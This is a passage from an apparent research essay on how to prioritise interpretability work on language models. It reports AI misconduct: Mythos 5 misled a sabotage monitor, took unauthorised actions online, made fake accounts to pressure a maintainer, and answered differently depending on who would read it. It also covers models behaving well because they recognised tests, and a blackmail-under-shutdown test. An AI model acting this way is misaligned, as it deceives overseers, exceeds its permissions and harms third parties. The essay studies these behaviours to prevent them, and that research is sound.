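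A study of how Mythos 5 represents people would probably have missed this failure, which concerned the model's own situation and its tendency to continue what it had started. A reminder of the exercise's limits given immediately before the model's next action stopped the failure 90 per cent of the time, but one given three turns earlier stopped it only 40 per cent of the time.

Two details do involve an audience. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27 per cent of its answers when the question was described as a private note, and in 13 per cent otherwise, so its answers may have depended partly on who would read them. Its reasoning also misled a monitor, a second model that checks transcripts for sabotage and recklessness. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the actions when it could see the written reasoning, and about half of the actions when researchers removed it. Anthropic found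 no attempt at concealment, so Mythos 5 may again have misled a reader without modelling that reader.

The break-ins show that studying the parts that model people can't be the whole of a safety programme, but the argument is only that it should come early. The strongest reason is that deception can hide every other kind of failure from the people looking for it. Other incidents also involve people more directly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute reported that these included creating fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a software project, which works only if the maintainer believes the accounts belong to real people.

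### Goals and planning

*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) gives the most ambitious reason to start with goals instead. Suppose a model contains a general search process that finds plans for whatever goal it receives, and also an internal concept that matches what its developers want. The developers could then make that concept the search's goal. They would still have to choose a goal that is safe to pursue, but they would not have to rely on training to instill it.

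Critics of the proposal expect efficient planners to rely on shortcuts that suit only one goal. For example, a chess program's table of winning endgames is useless if the goal changes to having as many pawns as possible. Wentworth replies that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, straight-line distance helps a planner find a route to any destination.

The thin evidence so far favours the critics. In *Searching for Goals*, researchers could partly redirect the reflexes of a small game-playing agent, but found no long-range reasoning that they could redirect. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) describes a search through three families of language models, with up to 70 billion parameters, for places where the activations represent a later output and shape the text before it. These places formed only in models of certain sizes and designs. Even a reliable method for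 reading goals might not have prevented the break-ins, because Anthropic found no goal beyond the models' assigned task.

### Awareness of being tested

There is a different reason to study a model's ability to recognise tests early, which is that it affects the evidence about everything else. Neel Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which looked perfectly aligned in Anthropic's tests but could often tell it was being tested.

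Models don't always mention such suspicions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. The descriptions showed that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes took a situation to be a test without saying so. They also revealed what models had inferred about users, such as their occupation, so researchers can use one tool to study both candidates. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), misalignment that a model doesn't put into words is now a priority for Anthropic's interpretability team.

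Test awareness may not be a single part either. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that models' ability to tell tests from real use largely disappeared when researchers swapped the formats of the two. The best score was 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Steering an 8-billion-parameter model towards "evaluation" made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, and steering it towards "deployment" made it less likely, the opposite of what one would expect if it behaved well only when it thought someone was watching. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports results that make a definite location seem more likely. Steering along an evaluation direction made models say more often that they were being tested, and after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) this worked in fewer and more consistent layers.

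Whatever in a model represents how real a situation is could matter both when a model recognises a test and when it mistakes a real network for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did. Test awareness could also spoil experiments on deception, because a model that recognises the used-car sale as a test might be honest with both buyers. This is a strong reason to study test awareness before, or at least alongside, the parts that model people.

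### The assistant's own character

Developers also train a model to play a particular character, the helpful assistant. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists developing the ideal version of this character among its alignment team's tasks. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the character to a single direction in activation space. Models move away from the assistant end of this direction when users deliberately push them, and also during some ordinary conversations. Measuring a model's position along this one direction might therefore warn of many kinds of misconduct, whether or not they involve deception.

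Knowing which character a model is playing would also help researchers interpret a lie. Shkolnikov points out that if a prompt casts a model as a dishonest trader, the dishonest goal belongs to the role and may not be the model's own. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that, in practice, researchers struggle to tell whether they have changed what a model believes or only led it to play along.

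But a direction this broad can't show how a particular harm comes about, and nobody has shown that a separable part of the network produces it. A model can also do harm while staying in character. Mythos 5 spent most of its session looking for an email address and a phone number to finish its assigned task, roughly as a diligent assistant would.

A single lie could involve all four candidates. To hide the car's fault, the model might use what the buyer knows, the aim of making a sale, a judgment about whether the sale is real, and the role of a salesman. Researchers could trace the lie back from the answer to find which of these mattered, then use the result to choose which part to study first.

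## Ranking modules for detailed study

Researchers can trace a lie back to its source only after a model has told one. To plan ahead, a team has to compare well-tested parts that probably don't matter much with doubtful parts that might matter a great deal. A simple rule for doing so is

priority = P(real) × P(risk) × value ÷ cost

P(real) is the chance that the candidate is a real module, and P(risk) is the chance that it bears on a risky behaviour. Value is what researchers would gain from understanding it if both are true, on a scale from 0 to 10. Cost is measured in months of work. The rule is only an illustration, and the numbers in this example are invented.

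| Candidate | P(real) | P(risk) | Value | Cost | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's inferred intent | 0.8 | 0.5 | 10 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Theory-of-mind units | 0.4 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Arithmetic neurons | 0.9 | 0.05 | 10 | 2 | 0.225 |

Each module's priority is the expected value of spending a month studying it. The arithmetic neurons are the most likely to form a real module and the quickest to study, but they probably have little to do with anything dangerous. The theory-of-mind units might be important, but the evidence that they form a module is weak and they would take a long time to explain.

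The gap between 0.2 and 0.225 is meaningless, because raising P(risk) for arithmetic from 5 to 10 per cent would double its score. Errors also multiply, so if the two probabilities and the value are each twice what they should be, and the cost is half what it should be, the score is 16 times too high. User intent's lead is more robust, since halving its score twice still leaves it at 0.25, just ahead of arithmetic.

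### When a test is worth its cost

If a team starts on the theory-of-mind units without testing them, there is a 60 per cent chance that it will spend ten months on a module that doesn't exist, so the expected waste is six months (0.6 × 10). A perfect test that took one month would avoid all of this waste. It would cut the expected time from ten months to five (1 + 0.4 × 10), so the priority would double to 0.4.

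In general, a perfect test is worth doing if it takes less time than

(1 − P(real)) × cost

This comes to 0.8 months for user intent and 0.2 months for arithmetic, so a one-month test of either would take more time than it saved. Testing first helps most when a candidate is doubtful and would take a long time to study.

Tests can be wrong, because self-repair can hide a real module and a crude ablation can make ordinary units look special. Suppose the test passes 80 per cent of real modules and 20 per cent of false ones. The theory-of-mind units would then have a 44 per cent chance of passing and, if they passed, about a 73 per cent chance (0.32/0.44) of being a real module. The expected time would be 1 + 0.44 × 10, or 5.4 months, and the priority would be about 0.3, so even this unreliable test is better than none.

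The six months are an upper limit, because work on a false module can still be useful. If a team set out to explain theory-of-mind units and found that they track objects, it would have learned something about how the model answers questions about beliefs.

### Where the rule breaks down

The rule scores each candidate separately, which is a mistake when modules interact. Suppose refusing a harmful request depends on one part that infers the user's intent and another that weighs this intent against the request. Understanding one of them is worth 2 points, but understanding both is worth 12. A third part is worth 4 points on its own. Each of the three takes four months to study and is certain to be real and relevant. Under the rule, the third part scores 1.0 and the other two score 0.5 each, although studying those two together would yield 1.5 points a month. Scoring groups of modules would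 fix this, but with 20 modules there are 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three to score.

Studying one part of a model can also make other parts easier to study. A team that has explained how a model uses lookbacks to answer questions about beliefs will probably find it easier to explain other kinds of memory. The rule would undervalue the lookback mechanism because it counts only what a study reveals about the part itself.

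The rule also assumes that a candidate is either a module or not. Shared machinery, such as the attention heads that detect outdated records, would not count as a module, but it may still be small enough to study and important for deception. Knowledge of a fact can be even more spread out. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Researchers could interpret such a mechanism, but the rule would give it a score near zero because it isn't a module. A better first factor would be the chance that researchers can find and test the mechanism, whether or not it is a module.

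### From a rough map to a circuit

A team that maps first would work in three stages:

1. **Rough map.** Run attribution patching or a localizer on many kinds of task, including prompts that provoke the risky behaviour, and list the candidates.
2. **Verified part.** Ablate the highest-ranked candidates, compare them with matched random units, and look for double dissociations. Then check on new conversations that ablating a candidate changes the risky behaviour.
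3. **Circuit.** Trace how the surviving part computes its output, and predict the effects of edits before making them.

Each stage takes more work per part than the last and covers fewer parts. The team will often have to go back a stage, because a circuit may run through several modules and through parts that the map left out. In the car salesman example, the circuit might begin where the model stores what the buyer knows and end in general machinery for choosing words.

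There is little evidence that working in this order saves time overall. The best example is the CSS experiment, in which researchers decomposed only the relevant weights. But they chose CSS themselves, so the result shows the benefit of having a narrow target, not of using a map to find one.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which researchers gave a model a hidden goal and other researchers tried to discover it. Repeating this exercise with three groups of teams could directly test whether a map of the model's modules helps. One group would get the map, another a map with shuffled labels, and the third no map, and the experimenters would count the hours each team needed. Including the shuffled map would show whether accurate information helps or whether any map makes people search more systematically. The count should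 include the time spent making the map, although a team could spread that time over several investigations of the same model.

### Using connections to rank features

A small experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) measured how well one can predict which of several similar features affects a model's behaviour. The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but has features that read from one layer and write to later ones. Researchers usually characterise a feature by the texts that activate it most and the words it directly promotes, but two features can match on both and still have different effects.

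For example, two features that respond to the word "green" and to texts about the colour were both active when a model had to name the colour of grass. Inhibiting the first changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the second had no effect. This was because the first fed into later features for naming colours, including one for saying "green", while the second fed into features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes. These connections suggested that the second feature would affect answers about hex codes. When the model was asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting that feature did change the answer, from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

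The researchers ranked each feature's connections with a measure called TWERA, which combines the weight between two features with how often they are active together. They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, each with exactly one feature that changed the answer to a given prompt when inhibited. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to be the one that worked. The score for a ranking was

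normalised rank = (position of the right feature − 1) / (number of features − 1)

This is 0 for a perfect ranking and averages 0.5 for guessing. The results depended on what Opus knew about each feature:

| Information about each feature | Normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it | 0.457 |
| Texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Texts and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

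The usual descriptions were therefore barely better than guessing, and adding the connections helped modestly. In a group of four, a score of 0.446 corresponds to an average position of 2.3 for the right feature, and 0.355 to about 2.1. Someone who tested the features in order would save roughly one test in every four groups. That saving is negligible when a test means steering a model once, but an equally good ranking would be more useful if each test took a month. There were also only ten groups, and they were deliberately difficult. Anthropic asks readers to treat these posts like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

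The post also applies the method to a safety problem. In a test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. The researchers found several features related to desperation, but only one had connections suggesting that the model would act on desperation and not just discuss it. That feature was also the only one of them that made the model resort to blackmail when amplified. The experiment shows that the feature can produce blackmail, but not that it would be the cause if a model resorted to blackmail without steering.

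The same idea would help estimate P(risk) for modules. A candidate user-intent module that feeds strongly into parts that matter for refusals should get a higher value than one that feeds mainly into parts that adjust the tone of a reply. Anthropic expects the analysis to extend to any component that a single vector in the residual stream can describe. A module of a thousand neurons writes a thousand such vectors, so researchers would first need a way to summarise them.

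### How two teams choose their problems

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind chooses a problem before it chooses which part of a model to study. According to Nanda and colleagues, the team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, partly because progress was disappointing. It now picks a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help make advanced AI safe, and a proxy task, a problem on today's models that can be used to measure progress towards that goal. For example, if the North Star is to stop models behaving differently when tested, the proxy task might be to suppress this behaviour in one current model.

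Nanda and colleagues' main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which looked perfectly aligned because it recognised the tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness from its activations, its measured rate of misalignment rose from zero to about 8 per cent. They didn't need to know how the model recognised tests to do this. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders, despite years of research, did no better. Nanda and colleagues conclude that researchers should try prompting, probes and steering first, and use more complex methods only when these fail.

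They also regret spending much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders on measures of accuracy and sparsity without learning whether the improvements were useful. When they tried the autoencoders on practical tasks, some of their expectations were wrong. For example, classifiers built from autoencoder features mostly didn't generalise better to new kinds of text. They still consider autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but recommend building a dataset when the target is already known.

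Maps of modules carry the same risk. A team could spend a year raising clustering scores or the overlap between related tasks without helping anyone predict or prevent a failure. A map made by grouping neurons without tasks in mind is also a tool for discovery, so by the DeepMind team's reasoning, someone who already wants to know why a model deceives buyers should start with minimal pairs about buyers.

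One objection is that nobody can estimate the value of understanding something before they understand it. A commenter on the post points out that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, and argues that asking for a plan of impact steers people away from important science. Another reader replies that most progress comes from modest, incremental steps. The objection applies equally to the ranking rule, in which value is the hardest factor to estimate. The DeepMind team's partial answer is to limit curiosity-driven exploration, aiming for two weeks before looking for a task that can validate the results. A team that ranks modules could likewise reserve some time for low-scoring ones.

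Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Lindsey writes that the team used to aim mainly to decompose models completely, and that it now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is the need to explain incidents such as the break-ins during cybersecurity tests, which often requires finding out what a model was representing when it acted.

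Both teams start from problems, so their priorities shouldn't count as support for mapping modules first. Starting from a behaviour that has already occurred makes the work much more likely to bear on a real risk, but the team learns about dangers only after they appear. A map could complement this approach. After an incident, researchers could shorten their search by checking which known modules were involved. The map could also point to dangerous abilities that no incident has yet revealed.

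### If most neurons are legible

Ranking matters because detailed study is slow. It would be faster if neurons were much easier to understand than researchers have assumed, as Nick Cammarata of the AI startup Goodfire argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata helped find the early examples of polysemantic neurons that made superposition the leading explanation, and now thinks he and others misread them. One famous neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now says it responds to a V shape common to both.

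Cammarata blames the rest of the confusion on weak tools and on design flaws in InceptionV1. He retrained the network on the same data with ordinary improvements, and found 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, where he had once found almost none. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car, instead of combining unrelated things as superposition would predict.

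In language models, he attributes most apparent polysemanticity to neurons that extend their function step by step. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. He estimates that about 90 per cent of the poles have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. His 2023 project at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable.

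Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that these percentages depend on the minimum activation counted and on what counts as one job. The definition of a job matters a great deal for maps. If an idea and its usual topic count as one job, neurons that serve both are legible, but they still don't separate the functions a mapmaker wants to separate.

The follow-up study *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives firmer support. It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Ablating the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' neuron activations on each forward pass raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent, so researchers can concentrate on the strong ones. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron they studied. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random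 texts with 95 per cent accuracy. Replacing an ablated neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description repaired 73 per cent as much damage as the best possible simulation could have. Telling a passage about Colorado from random text doesn't take a precise description, so the 95 per cent figure is weaker evidence than the simulation result, which depends on how active the neuron is at each token.

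Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons output instead of what activates them. In about 1 per cent or less of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to the Goodfire work, testingthewaters (2026) adds that outsiders can't tell whether these techniques apply to models whose designs are secret, though at least some of the work probably carries over.

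Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, because someone could know what every neuron does without knowing how the neurons interact. The 1.8 million neurons of Qwen2.5-32B form more than a trillion pairs, and a circuit explains how particular neurons work together on a particular input. Legible neurons would make both maps and circuits easier to build, because clustering algorithms could assign each neuron to one group with less distortion. Researchers would still need to identify the circuits that matter for safety.

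### When detailed study becomes cheap

AI agents can already do part of the work. If an agent needed one minute to describe a neuron, describing all 1.8 million neurons of Qwen2.5-32B would take it nearly three and a half years. A thousand agents would finish in 30 hours, so there would be no reason to decide which neurons to describe first.

If automation cut every study time in the first table to a tenth, the rule would give the same order, since every score would rise tenfold. But studying all three candidates would take 1.6 months instead of 16, so a team could study them all and the order would hardly matter.

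Costs probably won't fall so evenly, because people will still have to check the results. Suppose checking takes half a month for each candidate, however fast the agents are:

| Candidate | Agents' work (months) | Checking (months) | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's inferred intent | 0.4 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| Theory-of-mind units | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Arithmetic neurons | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The theory-of-mind units now rank well above arithmetic, because the effort needed to study them had lowered their rank. When analysis takes little effort, difficult candidates that might be important therefore rank above easy ones that probably aren't.

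Automation may also let researchers investigate a model without first dividing it into modules, a step that two studies skipped. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to pick individual neurons for safety tasks, based on their outputs and the texts that activate them. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods, and helped auditors find behaviours hidden in a model by fine-tuning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI agents their tool for describing activations in words and had them investigate deliberately misaligned models. These agents did better than agents without the tool, and could succeed without access to the model's training data.

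Checking is harder to automate, because a plausible description can miss what matters. For example, the standard automated description of the "John" neuron covers the texts that activate it but doesn't mention "John". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful to the model's internal workings, so they confirmed their findings with independent methods. If agents produce millions of such descriptions, a ranking rule will still help people decide which to check first.
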